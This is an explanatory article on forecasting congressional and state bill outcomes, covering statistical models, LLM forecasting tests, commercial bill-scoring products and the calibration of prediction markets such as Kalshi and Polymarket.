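Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, built an early model of this kind. Their data covered 51,762 House bills from 1993 to 2011, of which committees reported 13.2%. They used logistic regression, which adds evidence on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

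Each $x$ is 1 if the bill has a certain feature, such as a sponsor who sits on the committee, and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting procedure chooses the weights $w$ that make the past outcomes most probable, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

Yano and colleagues fitted their model on eight Congresses and tested it on the next one, the 111th, in which 828 of 6,571 bills survived committee.

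| Features | Errors | Survivors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (every bill dies) | 12.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Sponsor, committee membership and date | 11.8% | 119 | 69 |
| Those, plus an estimate of the chair's vote | 10.8% | 232 | 111 |
| Sponsor features, plus words in the bill and title | 9.8% | 287 | 106 |
| Everything | 9.6% | 314 | 120 |

The full model made 23% fewer errors than a rule that predicts every bill will die. Its predictions of survival were right 72% of the time, but it missed 514 of the 828 bills that survived. Tests on the two preceding Congresses gave similar results.

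The researchers estimated the chair's vote from the chair's past floor votes on bills with similar wording. Adding estimates for the rest of the committee didn't help, which fits the chair's control over what the committee takes up.

The words that predicted survival mostly came from minor bills. "Designate" and "located" appear in the titles of bills that name federal buildings, and "interior" probably indicates local land transfers. "Revenue", "energy" and "security" predicted failure. Yano and colleagues suggest that members introduce some bills with these words only to take a position, and that committees fold others, especially tax bills, into larger ones. The model counts the folded bills as failures even if the larger bill becomes law.

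The word "speaker" was one of the strongest predictors of a bill's failure because of a flaw in the data. The first ten bill numbers in a Congress are reserved for the Speaker, and the dataset recorded unused numbers as bills that had died, so the model learned this error as if it were a real political pattern.

Committees differ greatly in the share of bills they report, from about half at Appropriations to 7% at Ways and Means, yet including the committee's identity made the predictions worse. The researchers suspected that the pattern from earlier Congresses didn't carry over to later ones.

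### How Nay's model works

Nay predicted whether bills in both chambers would become law. The model first represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector. A small neural network learns these numbers by predicting each word in a text from the words around it and adjusting the numbers after each mistake. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar numbers.

Nay trained one such language model on bills that had become law and another on bills that had failed. Each sentence $s$ of a new bill then gets a probability from Bayes' rule:

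$$P(\text{law}\mid s)=\frac{\pi\,P(s\mid \text{law})}{\pi\,P(s\mid \text{law})+(1-\pi)\,P(s\mid \text{failed})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of the chamber's bills that became law in all earlier Congresses. If $\pi$ is 4% and a sentence is ten times as likely under the model of successful bills as under the model of failed ones, the probability that it comes from a successful bill is 29%. The bill's text score is the average of its sentences' probabilities, so a bill with one such sentence and nine neutral ones scores 6.5%.

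The next step adds variables for the sponsor's party, years in Congress and committee posts, and for the bill's number of cosponsors, chamber, month, official subject and text length. A logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosted machine each combine these variables with the text scores. The last two build many decision trees, which split bills into groups by one feature after another. Trees can find combinations that a simple sum misses, for instance that cosponsors matter more in one chamber than the other.

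A final logistic regression weights the three methods' predictions, a technique called stacking. To set the weights, Nay divided the training bills into parts and had each method predict the outcomes of bills in a part it hadn't been trained on. Otherwise, the method that had best memorized the training bills would get too much weight.

Nay also tested the model in chronological order. The model used only earlier Congresses to predict the 107th (2001–2003). Nay then added the 107th to the training data to predict the 108th, and so on up to the 113th, for 68,863 predictions in total. Nay ran the test twice, once with each bill's earliest text and once with its latest. The percentages below show how much each version improved on the base rate for the bill's chamber.

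| Information | AUC | Brier score | Improvement | Log loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.58 | 0.035 | | 0.157 | |
| Text at introduction | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0% | 0.154 | 2% |
| Context at introduction | 0.83 | 0.031 | 11% | 0.131 | 17% |
| Both at introduction | 0.85 | 0.029 | 17% | 0.122 | 22% |
| Latest text | 0.93 | 0.027 | 23% | 0.127 | 19% |
| Latest context | 0.87 | 0.028 | 20% | 0.118 | 25% |
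| Both, latest | 0.96 | 0.021 | 40% | 0.083 | 47% |

The Brier scores are rounded to three decimals, so the 17% could be anything from about 14% to 20%.

For a calibrated model, the percentage improvement in the Brier score equals the gap, in percentage points, between the average forecast for bills that became law and the average for bills that failed. About 3.6% of bills became law, so a 17% improvement means that the eventual laws got an average forecast of about 20% on the day of introduction, and the failures about 3%. The model can pick out promising bills, but it still gives most of the bills that become law a low chance.

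At introduction, the sponsor's membership in the majority party was among the strongest predictors of success, and the sponsor's years in Congress also helped. Taxation and foreign trade were the subjects most strongly associated with failure, partly because Congress merges tax bills into others. House bills became law more often than Senate bills (4.3% against 2.5%), but after the model accounted for other factors, starting in the House slightly lowered a bill's predicted chances. Nay also used the language models to find the words closest to "technology patent", which included "software" for failed House bills and "computational" for failed Senate bills. These results describe patent bills before 2015 and are not a reason to lower the forecast for an AI bill.

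A feature can correlate with legislative success and still add almost nothing to a forecast. Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026), in *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress*, measured how much members' floor speeches rely on evidence rather than intuition. Members who used more evidence-based language had higher Legislative Effectiveness Scores, even after adjustment for seniority, party and leadership posts. But the raw correlation was 0.14, so this language accounts for about 2% of the variation between members. The study also concerns sponsors, and most of a bill's fate depends on other people.

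### What the latest text gives away

Most of the jump from 0.85 to 0.96 probably comes from whether a bill had a later version, rather than from the content of its amendments. For 87% of the bills, the latest text was the text as introduced, because the bill had gone no further. The other 13% had a later version, which usually means that a committee or a chamber had acted, and nearly every bill that becomes law has such a version.

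Suppose that every bill that became law had a later version. Then 28% of the bills with a later version became law, and none of the others did. A forecaster could ignore the bills' contents, give each bill with a later version a 28% chance of becoming law and every other bill a 0% chance, and score as follows.

| Forecast | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nay's full model at introduction | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.122 |
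| "Is there a later version?" | 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.077 |
| Nay's full model with the latest text | 0.96 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Predictions based on this one question would nearly match the full model's AUC and have a lower log loss. The comparison slightly favors this method, because the 28% comes from the same bills and a single law without a later version would make the log loss infinite. Still, a model could get the high scores in the last row without any insight into what the bills would do.

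The effects of individual features support the same conclusion. Longer bills were less likely to pass in the data from introduction but more likely to pass in the latest data, as one would expect if bills grow as they advance. In the latest data, bills with a text dated in the second year of a Congress were also more likely to pass, because the later date often meant that someone had updated an older bill.

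The latest bill texts may reveal even more about the outcome. After both chambers pass a bill, clerks prepare an "enrolled" copy for the president, with a standard opening that earlier versions lack. It is unclear from Nay's article whether the latest texts included enrolled copies. If they did, the only remaining uncertainty for those bills was whether the president would veto them.

A forecaster in June should take account of a markup in May. But the test was unfair because it used each bill's last recorded version, which for a successful bill could date from just before it became law. A fair test would set the same cutoff date for every bill, say June 30 of the second year, use only the versions that existed then, and predict what happened afterwards. Until someone publishes such a test, 0.85 is the better guide to how well the model can predict a new bill's fate, and 0.96 shouldn't be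 used for any bill that is still pending.

The Affordable Care Act became law as H.R. 3590, a bill that was originally about housing taxes. The model gave the bill a 23% chance of passing based on its original text and 60% based on its latest text. The 23% forecast was well above the 5% base rate, but it didn't predict anything about health care because the original text didn't cover it. The model was more useful on the 296 other bills that mentioned the Affordable Care Act in their titles. All of them failed, and their average forecast at introduction was 3%.

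### Models for state legislatures

In *How Predictable is Your State?*, Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), who worked at FiscalNote, extended this approach to all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They collected about a million bills from legislatures' websites. Because procedures differ so much, they built separate models for each chamber of each state, again stacking three learning methods. The only text they used from each bill was its official title and description, about 35 words out of an average of 11,000.

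The table gives averages across states. The first row always predicts the more common outcome in the state.

| Information | Accuracy | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | 68% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Title and description | 73% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Sponsors | 76% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Committee and bill details | 81% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Sponsors, committee and bill details | 85% | 0.32 | 0.82 |
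| All of the above | 86% | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| All of the above, plus later events | 94% | 0.16 | 0.97 |

At introduction, the full models made 56% fewer errors than the simple rule and cut log loss by 48%. When later events were included, the reductions were 81% and 73%. These are much larger than Nay's improvements, but the models in the two studies predict different outcomes.

Eidelman and colleagues predicted floor action, which they defined as passing the first chamber or getting a recorded floor vote there. On average, 41% of a state's bills got that far, so their data contained a far higher share of successes than data on enactment in Congress would. Bills still face several stages after floor action. In California's 2023–2024 session, 60% of the bills that passed their first chamber became law. A California bill with a 90% chance of passing its first chamber would therefore have about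 a 54% chance of enactment, assuming it then did as well as the average bill that passed its first chamber.

The test was also easier than Nay's. The researchers used tenfold cross-validation, in which a model trains on nine tenths of the bills and predicts the remaining tenth, repeating this until it has predicted them all. They don't describe any rule requiring the training bills to be earlier than the test bills. Suppose a new committee chair blocked nearly every insurance bill in 2015. A model trained on most of that year's bills would learn this pattern and correctly predict that the rest would fail, but a forecaster in January 2015 couldn't have done so because those outcomes weren't yet known.

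The mixing of sessions matters most for the committee features, which improved the state models more than sponsors or text did. In Yano and colleagues' test on a future Congress, including the committee's identity made predictions worse. Some of the apparent value of committee information in the states may come from mixing sessions, though the published figures don't show how much.

Two other features could have given the model information about a bill's outcome. One is the current status of any companion bill, which is harmless if recorded on the day of introduction but reveals a lot about the outcome if recorded later. The other is a score for each sponsor's past success, which would reflect the outcome if it counted the bill being predicted. The researchers state that they used only information available at introduction, but they don't explain how they dated either feature.

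The 94% score has the same weakness as Nay's 0.96. It mixes bills that stopped in January with bills one step from a vote. The later events it reflects include committee decisions, votes and readings up to floor action, and in many states a bill with a favorable report and a second reading is close to that point.

The differences between states still help an advocate decide which evidence to look at in each state. Having sponsors from both parties ranked among the top five sponsor features in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi, but below 200th in Minnesota, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Majority-party sponsorship was the top sponsor feature in Wisconsin and nearly irrelevant in Texas, where the parties have less control over the agenda. Predictions from bill text alone did worse than the simple rule in several states, including Connecticut and New Jersey.

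### Testing AI systems on AI bills

Large language models can read a whole bill, along with news about it, and estimate its probability of passing without special training. As part of PolicyCast, their dataset of AI policies, Le and colleagues tested this on 99 AI bills with known outcomes. Governments had adopted 38 and rejected or dropped 61. The researchers gave the models a summary of each bill, its provisions and the 2.5% enactment rate for federal AI bills, and asked for the probability that it would pass.

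They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on adopted bills and its accuracy on failed bills. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill was in the US Congress | 0.86 |
| Bill text | 0.80 |
| Bill text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several AI agents and a final synthesis | 0.96 |

The rule in the first row needs no AI. It checks only whether a bill is federal, which separates most successes from most failures because federal bills usually fail and many of the adopted measures in the set came from other governments. Predictions based on reading the text were less accurate. But the rule would not help anyone choose between two federal bills, because it gives both the same prediction.

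Adding earlier events raised the score to 0.89, but with so few bills, the lead over the simple rule is only two to four correct answers. The timing of the sources is also a problem. In an audit of 50 policies, the researchers checked 320 proposed events and confirmed quotations for 289. Of the events they kept, 229 came from analyses published after the date of the bill. An analyst who knows that a bill passed tends to mention the events that led to its passage, so even a correctly dated event can hint at the result. Of the 99 bills, 64% had no recorded events, so the whole gain came from the others. If analysts write more about bills that pass, the fact that a bill has any recorded events also hints at the result.

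The 0.96 came from eight copies of a language model playing different parties. They exchanged views for three rounds, and a final call combined them. The models were trained after 64% of the bills had been decided, so the result isn't a clean forecast. For example, training data from 2025 may include news that a 2024 bill became law, in which case the model's answer is recall. Le and colleagues removed phrases such as "signed into law" from the summaries, but this doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

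They also tested for such knowledge directly, with six questions about events from 2023 onward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a detail that suggested it knew of the event in all six answers. A version of GPT-3.5 did so in four, although its stated training cutoff was September 2021. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but a stated cutoff is weak evidence that a model doesn't know about later events. The records of which models and bills were used in some of the passage tests are also incomplete, and the researchers don't regard the scores as a fully controlled test. In a separate trial on 15 bills, letting agents talk to each other didn't change the passage predictions, which makes it harder to attribute the 0.96 to discussion.

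Even a genuine 0.96 would be less impressive on ordinary federal bills, because so few become law. If 25 of 1,000 bills became law, a system that was right about 96% of the laws and 96% of the failures would correctly flag 24 laws and wrongly flag 39 failures, so only 38% of its positive predictions would come true. At 0.89, the figure would be 17%. This problem is not visible in the 99 test bills because 38% of them passed. The researchers also converted the probabilities to yes-or-no answers before scoring them, so the results don't show whether the probabilities were well calibrated.

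The main language models in the study, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, are far behind those available in late 2026, and newer systems may well do better. Testing them on old bills is a poor way to find out, because each new model's training data includes more of the outcomes. The reliable method is to ask about pending bills, record the answers with their dates and wait for the outcomes. A good result on a general forecasting benchmark can't replace this, because such benchmarks often combine questions on elections, prices and wars into one score, and a system could do well overall while predicting bills no better than the base rate. A useful benchmark would report results on legislative questions separately and compare them with the base rate for each legislature.

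### From public websites to paid products

For some years anyone could look up a bill's chances for free. GovTrack began publishing its own estimates in 2012. In 2017 it showed scores from PredictGov, a site Nay founded with the law professors J. B. Ruhl and Oliver Goodenough through their company, Skopos Labs. According to Vanderbilt University's *Curious what Congress will do?*, PredictGov updated every score daily, and only bills with little or no controversy reached 40%.

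Vanderbilt University's article credits PredictGov with predicting that the bill to replace the Affordable Care Act would be shelved, because the site gave it a 15% chance of becoming law. Since the bill never became law, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.0225, which is worse than the 0.0016 for a forecast at the 4% base rate. The 15% may have been reasonable for a bill with the majority's backing, but a single failure can't confirm that, since most bills fail.

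GovTrack no longer carries the Skopos Labs scores, and the method moved into a product for lawyers. In February 2020, the legal research service Westlaw Edge added a tool that uses more than 250 factors to give each federal bill a "Probability of Enactment", according to ABA Journal's *New feature in Westlaw Edge predicts legislative outcomes*. The headline of Above the Law's *Westlaw Uses AI To Prove Legislatures Are Entirely Predictable* (2020) is a much stronger claim than Nay's results support. Other companies sell forecasts for state bills too. Insight Engine's *Legislative forecasts explained* describes a likelihood of enactment for bills in Congress and every state legislature, available only to Pro subscribers.

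FiscalNote's product splits the forecast into stages. Stowe (2025), in *Bill Forecasts in PolicyNote*, describes two scores for each chamber, one for reaching the floor and one for passing once there. A customer who sees a floor score of 95% could easily take it for the bill's chance of becoming law. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of reaching the floor in each chamber, a 95% chance of passing each floor vote and a 90% chance of getting past the governor. Its chance of enactment is

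$$0.60\times0.95\times0.60\times0.95\times0.90 = 0.29$$

The second chamber's scores should be conditional on the bill having passed the first, or multiplying the scores will give too low a result. Legislatures rarely vote bills down, so most of the uncertainty is in the scores for reaching the floor. Stowe lists majority support, timing and cosponsors among the main influences on the forecasts, but gives no figures for forecast accuracy.

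### Using a model's number

Forecasters should start from a model's score instead of the base rate, because the score already reflects many of the same facts. If it accounts for the sponsor's party and a committee report, raising it again for either one counts the evidence twice. The score is worth adjusting only for information the model lacks, such as a committee chair's private objection or a promise to attach the text to the defense bill. A market price can respond to such news within minutes, but a model's score stays the same until its data change.

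Old training data can make every score too high. About 3.6% of bills became law in the Congresses that Nay tested, compared with 1.7% in the 118th. If a vendor's model is still calibrated to the older rate, the user can correct a score by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, which is 0.46 here. A score of 20%, or odds of 0.25, then falls to odds of about 0.11, or a probability of about 10%. This correction assumes that the model's features distinguish bills that become law from those that don't as well as they used to.

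Model scores also have predictable errors. A model trained on whether each numbered bill became law counts a bill as a failure even if its text was enacted inside another bill, so its score will understate the text's chance of becoming law. The score can overstate that chance for a minor House-passed bill, because leaders may replace its text with other legislation. Only 14 federal AI laws have been enacted since 2015, so a model can learn little from the text of AI bills. Its score for a bill that would regulate AI developers depends mostly on who sponsored the bill and which committees received it.

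In the Centre for Public Impact's *Inside the legislation lab* (2017), Nay explains that a bill given a 20% chance comes with a list of the factors that raise or lower that figure, which suggest how policymakers could improve its chances. According to Nay's own article, however, the estimated effects are not causal, so recruiting ten more cosponsors may raise the bill's predicted chance by more than its actual chance.

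In the same interview, Nay admits that people who work in Congress doubt the predictions. A vendor can answer them by publishing its original scores alongside what happened to each bill. If the scores are accurate, between 12 and 28 of every 100 bills scored near 20% should have become law. With only ten such bills, anything from none to four would be consistent with accurate scores, so a customer would learn very little about whether to trust the next one.

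## Reading prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Traders in prediction markets can act on news that a statistical model lacks. Two large markets are Kalshi, which the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Each sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who pays 30 cents for a "Yes" contract breaks even on average if the event has a 30% chance, so people usually read the price as a probability.

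### From a price to a probability

Every contract has a "Yes" side and a "No" side. If one trader offers 30 cents for Yes and another offers 70 cents for No, the exchange takes their combined dollar and gives each a share. One of the shares will eventually pay $1.

The bid is the most anyone is offering for Yes, and the ask is the least anyone will accept for it. Websites often show the midpoint as the probability, even if nobody has traded at that price. Prediction Hunt's price comparison page, *Which bills will become law in 2026?*, listed these quotes in late May 2026.

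| Subject of the contract | Kalshi bid and ask | Midpoint | Polymarket bid and ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing supply | 69¢, 75¢ | 72% | 70¢, 92¢ | 81% |
| Critical-minerals stockpile | 42¢, 47¢ | 44.5% | 48¢, 94¢ | 71% |
| Lawsuits over intimate deepfakes | 62¢, 68¢ | 65% | 6¢, 94¢ | 50% |
| Location checks on exported chips | 29¢, 36¢ | 32.5% | 9¢, 94¢ | 51.5% |
| Congressional review of AI-chip exports | 23¢, 28¢ | 25.5% | 5¢, 94¢ | 49.5% |

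Polymarket's last three midpoints are close to 50% because hardly anyone was offering to trade. A bid of 5 cents and an ask of 94 cents are consistent with almost any probability. Prediction Hunt nevertheless averaged the two platforms and put the AI-chip bill at about 38%, well above Kalshi's much narrower range. A forecaster should check the bid and ask before using a price, and ignore the midpoint if the two are far apart.

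Fees also let small pricing errors persist. Kalshi charges 7 cents × $p(1-p)$ per contract, where $p$ is the price in dollars. A trader who thinks the AI-chip bill has a 22% chance could sell Yes at 23 cents for an expected gain of 1 cent, but the fee would be 1.2 cents, so the trade would lose money on average.

A contract's price depends on its deadline as well as the event. Before the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, Polymarket had contracts on a strike by many dates. A week earlier, the February 28 contract traded at 20 cents and the December 31 contract at 75 cents (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *Whether Is Not When*). Traders thought a strike was likely that year but not that week. Dividing the first price by the second gives 27%, the chance of a strike by February 28 if one happened by December 31.

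The same calculation works for legislation. Solflare, an app that displays Kalshi's prices, showed a 4% chance that federal voter registration would require proof of citizenship before August 2026 and a 14% chance before January 2027. These prices implied about a 29% chance that the requirement, if it came in 2026, would come before August. The 4% covered only the period before August, so it understated the policy's overall chances.

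### What a contract pays out on

Polymarket's rules for its 2026 contracts on bills describe the subject of the legislation and give a bill number only as an example. The deepfake contract pays if Congress enacts any legislation that gives victims of intimate deepfakes a federal right to sue. S. 1837 would qualify, but so could a companion bill, a rival bill or a section of the annual defense act.

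This changes which base rate to compare with the price. In the earlier example of H.R. 900, the incident-reporting bill, a contract with Polymarket's wording would pay out in about 9% of the replays. That is more than the 6% for the bill's text, because a differently worded law that created the same duty would count, but less than the 15% for the policy, because an agency rule wouldn't count.

A contract's terms can also be narrower than its title. The contract titled "FISA Section 702 reauthorization" requires legislation that extends the surveillance law for two years. An 18-month extension would keep the program running, but the contract might not resolve to Yes. The contract on self-driving cars requires federal preemption of state and local laws, so it would probably resolve to No if a national safety standard left those laws in place.

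Kalshi and Polymarket treat unsigned bills differently. Under Polymarket's rules, a bill counts if it becomes law without a signature while Congress is in session. Kalshi's rules list only a signature or a veto override, so traders could dispute the outcome for an unsigned bill. Both platforms pay No after a pocket veto and set the deadline at the end of December, a few days before the 119th Congress ends.

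The source that a contract names can determine the payout. Andrew Hall's *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality* describes an example from the 2025 government shutdown. President Trump signed the bill that ended the shutdown on November 12, and Polymarket's contract for that date traded near 100%. But the rules relied on the Office of Personnel Management's status page, which didn't change until the next day, so Polymarket paid the traders who had bet on November 13.

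On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and anyone can dispute it. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputes. In a contract on Venezuela's 2024 election, traders had put Nicolás Maduro's chances at about 95%, and the government declared him the winner. UMA holders nevertheless voted to resolve the contract in favor of the opposition candidate, because the rules also referred to credible reporting. It is usually easier to settle whether a bill has become law. But another 2026 contract depends on whether an act "prohibits" data centers from raising household electricity bills, which might not be easier to settle if the act is 900 pages long.

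### How well political prices match outcomes

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, a separate project from the PolicyCast dataset, tested the calibration of market prices with 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Le sorted the trades by subject, size and time left, then fitted this equation to each group:

$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b\cdot\text{logit}(p)$$

Here logit means log-odds, $p$ is the market price and $p'$ is the share of such contracts that paid out. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, prices are calibrated. A slope $b$ above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The intercept $a$ shifts every estimate up or down.

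Prices in political markets were too close to 50% at almost every stage before the close. Kalshi's slope was 1.83 between a month and two days before the close, and 1.73 earlier than that. With a slope of 1.73 and $a = 0$, a 20% price implies a probability of about 8%, because the log-odds of 20% are −1.386, and multiplying them by 1.73 gives −2.398.

The table applies three of Le's slopes with $a = 0$. Political contracts on Polymarket had an average slope of 1.45. On Kalshi, contracts about the Trump administration, one of several groups in the politics category, had slopes from 0.54 to 1.64, depending on the time left.

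| Market price | Slope 1.73 | Slope 1.45 | Slope 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| 20% | 8% | 12% | 32% |
| 40% | 33% | 36% | 45% |
| 70% | 81% | 77% | 61% |
| 80% | 92% | 88% | 68% |

It is unclear which column applies to a bill, because Le's politics category mixes elections with government policy. Electoral College contracts had some of the highest slopes, from 1.53 to 2.87, but bills may be more like the contracts on the administration's actions. The slopes also come from far fewer separate events than trades. Thousands of people can trade on one election, and its result settles dozens of related contracts at once. Accounting for this made Le's standard errors about 50 times larger.

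Setting $a$ to 0 is also a simplification. About 40% of Kalshi's political contracts resolved Yes, far above the enactment rate for bills. If traders overestimate Yes on bills in general, $a$ should be negative. With $a = -0.5$ and a slope of 1.73, a 20% price becomes a 5% probability. Le publishes the intercepts for each group and recommends using them, but none of those groups consists only of bills.

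### Where the studies disagree

Two studies of the 2024 elections rank the exchanges in nearly opposite orders. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. According to its abstract, reprinted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges.

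*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared forecasts of the same races. For the presidency, Kalshi and three other markets had average Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which capped each trader's stake at $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and three poll-based models scored 0.241 to 0.252.

Comparing the same races is better, because Clinton and Huang's percentages partly depend on which questions each exchange listed. But the presidential scores reflect a single outcome. A forecaster who gave Trump a 59% chance every day would have scored about 0.17, and one who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. If Harris had won, the first forecaster would have scored worse, at about 0.35. Kalshi also beat the models in seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so those results add less evidence than seven independent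 races would.

Crane and Strumpf's result for the House is more useful for forecasting bills. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the election, and traders put less than $250,000 into them in total. FiveThirtyEight, one of the poll-based models, scored 0.192 on those races, and Kalshi scored 0.241. Contracts on bills often attract even less money.

*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) also found that trading volume mattered. Of 679 of Polymarket's most heavily traded contracts, 515 had prices within 25 percentage points of the outcome a week before they resolved. The average error was about 3 points for those 515, but the paper's figures imply an average of about 15 points across all 679. Prices missed by more than 25 points on 11% of the contracts that drew the most attention and on 29% of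 the rest, which still averaged nearly $6 million in trading.

The studies also disagree about unlikely events. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades. Buyers lost 19 cents per dollar spent on shares that cost less than 10 cents, though the range of uncertainty included no loss. Giving every contract equal weight reduced the loss to 6 cents. Grouping related contracts into events and weighting the events equally produced a 4-cent gain. In politics, cheap shares lost money and expensive ones gained under the first two methods.

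These losses are in the direction Le's slopes imply, but much smaller. With a slope of 1.73 and no intercept, an 8-cent share would pay out 1.4% of the time, and buyers would lose about 82 cents per dollar. A loss of 19 cents per dollar on the same share implies a payout rate of about 6.5%. The studies cover different mixes of subjects and time horizons, so both could be right on average, but the gap is a reason not to apply the 1.73 slope mechanically to very low prices.

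A bias toward unlikely outcomes is different from a bias toward Yes, because the unlikely outcome can be either Yes or No. The evidence for a Yes bias comes mainly from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that the probability of Yes was about 8 percentage points too high on average three days after a market opened, and about 1 point too high near the end. Fan and colleagues report that 74% of Polymarket's Yes/No markets resolved No, but that alone doesn't show a bias because Yes prices may have been low too.

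Most of this evidence supports lowering the estimate for a bill priced at 20%, and the studies differ mainly on how far. They conflict on a bill priced at 80%, where Le's slope would raise the estimate to 92% but Manifold's average error would lower it to 72%. Until someone measures these biases on bills, it is reasonable to lower a 20% price to between 10% and 15% if the deadline is months away, and to leave an 80% price unchanged.

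### Records on legislation

No published study appears to score forecasts of legislation separately from other forecasts on Kalshi, Polymarket or any other main platform, but Stanford researchers have assembled much of the data needed to do so. Bell's *Political Prediction Markets Dataset*, by Andrew Hall and Elliot Paschal (2026), sorts political contracts into 15 categories, such as elections, appointments and regulation. Its companion page, Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, counts more than 23,000 such contracts.

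Anyone using these data for bills will need to choose carefully when to measure the price. For contracts other than elections, Bell's reference price comes from two days before trading closes on Polymarket and one day before on Kalshi. By then, a bill may need only the president's signature, so a good score would be almost useless to an advocate, who needs to know how accurate the price was months earlier. The scores Bell calculates for up to 60 days ahead would be a better test.

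The closest thing to a track record on legislation is a group of 298 Manifold markets tagged "118th-congress". About 31% resolved Yes, while only 1.7% of bills became law in that Congress, so the group clearly isn't a sample of ordinary bills. Three days after the markets opened, their Brier score was 15% better than that of a 31% forecast for every question. It was 24% better halfway through and 59% better three days before they resolved.

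Those figures probably overstate Manifold's accuracy. The analysis left out markets that attracted fewer than three traders or resolved within a week, and nobody could have known either fact when making the early forecasts. A reader pointed this out, and the author decided to withdraw the post. Even if the figures are roughly right, the early prices were only slightly more informative than the group's base rate.

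The other platforms' records mostly cover subjects other than legislation. The evidence on PredictIt comes from elections. Good Judgment, which grew out of a research project on teams of skilled forecasters, built its reputation on geopolitical questions. Metaculus collects probabilities without bets. According to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the site's overall Brier score was listed as 0.126 at one time and 0.092 at another. Both scores cover every subject on the site, so neither shows how accurate its forecasts are for bills.

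Markets predict scheduled policy decisions well. Researchers including the Federal Reserve's Anthony Diercks found that Kalshi had a perfect record the day before the Fed's interest-rate decisions, according to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026). Fan and colleagues found the same for Polymarket on 51 decisions by five central banks. But for 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened, such as military strikes, they found that prices a day earlier were correct only 56% of the time.

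A floor vote that leaders have announced is much like an interest-rate decision, because leaders usually know the result beforehand. A last-minute decision to put a bill into a spending package is closer to a surprise strike, and many technology laws have passed that way. A market's record on rate decisions is therefore little help in judging its price for a bill that might pass as part of a spending package.

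### Fourteen bills on Polymarket

In February 2026, Polymarket opened contracts on several bills under the heading *Which bills will become law in 2026?* The table compares two copies of the page from May 15. The amount traded in each contract was the same in both, so nobody traded in the time between the two copies.

| Subject of the contract | Total traded | Price in one copy | Price in the other |
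|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Section 702 | $65,580 | 69% | 69% |
| Housing supply | $30,075 | 59% | 66% |
| Women's history museum | $3,056 | 23% | 32% |
| Showerhead rules | $206 | 32% | 52% |
| $2.50 coin | $192 | 17% | 24% |
| Renaming Dulles airport after Trump | $184 | 12% | 41% |
| Data centers and electricity bills | $87 | 20% | 26% |
| Film and TV tax deduction | $50 | 34% | 51% |
| Location checks on exported chips | $46 | 38% | 38% |
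| Self-driving cars | $28 | 27% | 44% |
| Credit-card networks | $27 | 20% | 48% |
| Lawsuits over intimate deepfakes | $13 | 67% | 67% |
| Critical-minerals stockpile | $1 | 42% | 35% |
| Congressional review of AI-chip exports | $0 | 23% | 46% |

Adding up the probabilities gives the number of contracts that should pay out. The sum is 4.8 in the first copy and 6.4 in the second, *Which bills will become law in 2026?* The expected number of laws changed by 1.6 without a single trade. A day earlier, the contract on chip location checks had stood at 60%, also with $46 traded, according to *Which bills will become law in 2026?*

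The first two contracts account for 96% of the money. The five on technology (deepfakes, chip location, chip exports, self-driving cars and data centers) had attracted $174 in total. Kalshi's version of the page had more trading, about $257,000 according to Solflare, so its prices are probably a better guide. But that is about as much as was traded on the House districts where Kalshi did worse than a polling model.

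The 67% price for the deepfake bill adds almost nothing to the base rate because only $13 has been traded, even though the price looks sensible. The Senate passed the bill in January, and 67% is not far above the 46–64% of recent Senate-passed bills that became law under their own numbers. The contract would also pay if the text became law inside another bill.

The contracts don't close until December 31, so they can't be scored yet, but we can calculate how they would score under different outcomes. The table gives Brier scores for the first copy's prices, for the same prices after applying Le's slope of 1.73, and for a forecast of 1.7% for every bill, the 118th Congress's base rate.

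| Contracts that pay Yes | Polymarket prices | Recalibrated prices | 1.7% for every bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.0003 |
| FISA only | 0.124 | 0.104 | 0.069 |
| FISA and housing | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.138 |
| The five with the highest prices | 0.115 | 0.091 | 0.345 |

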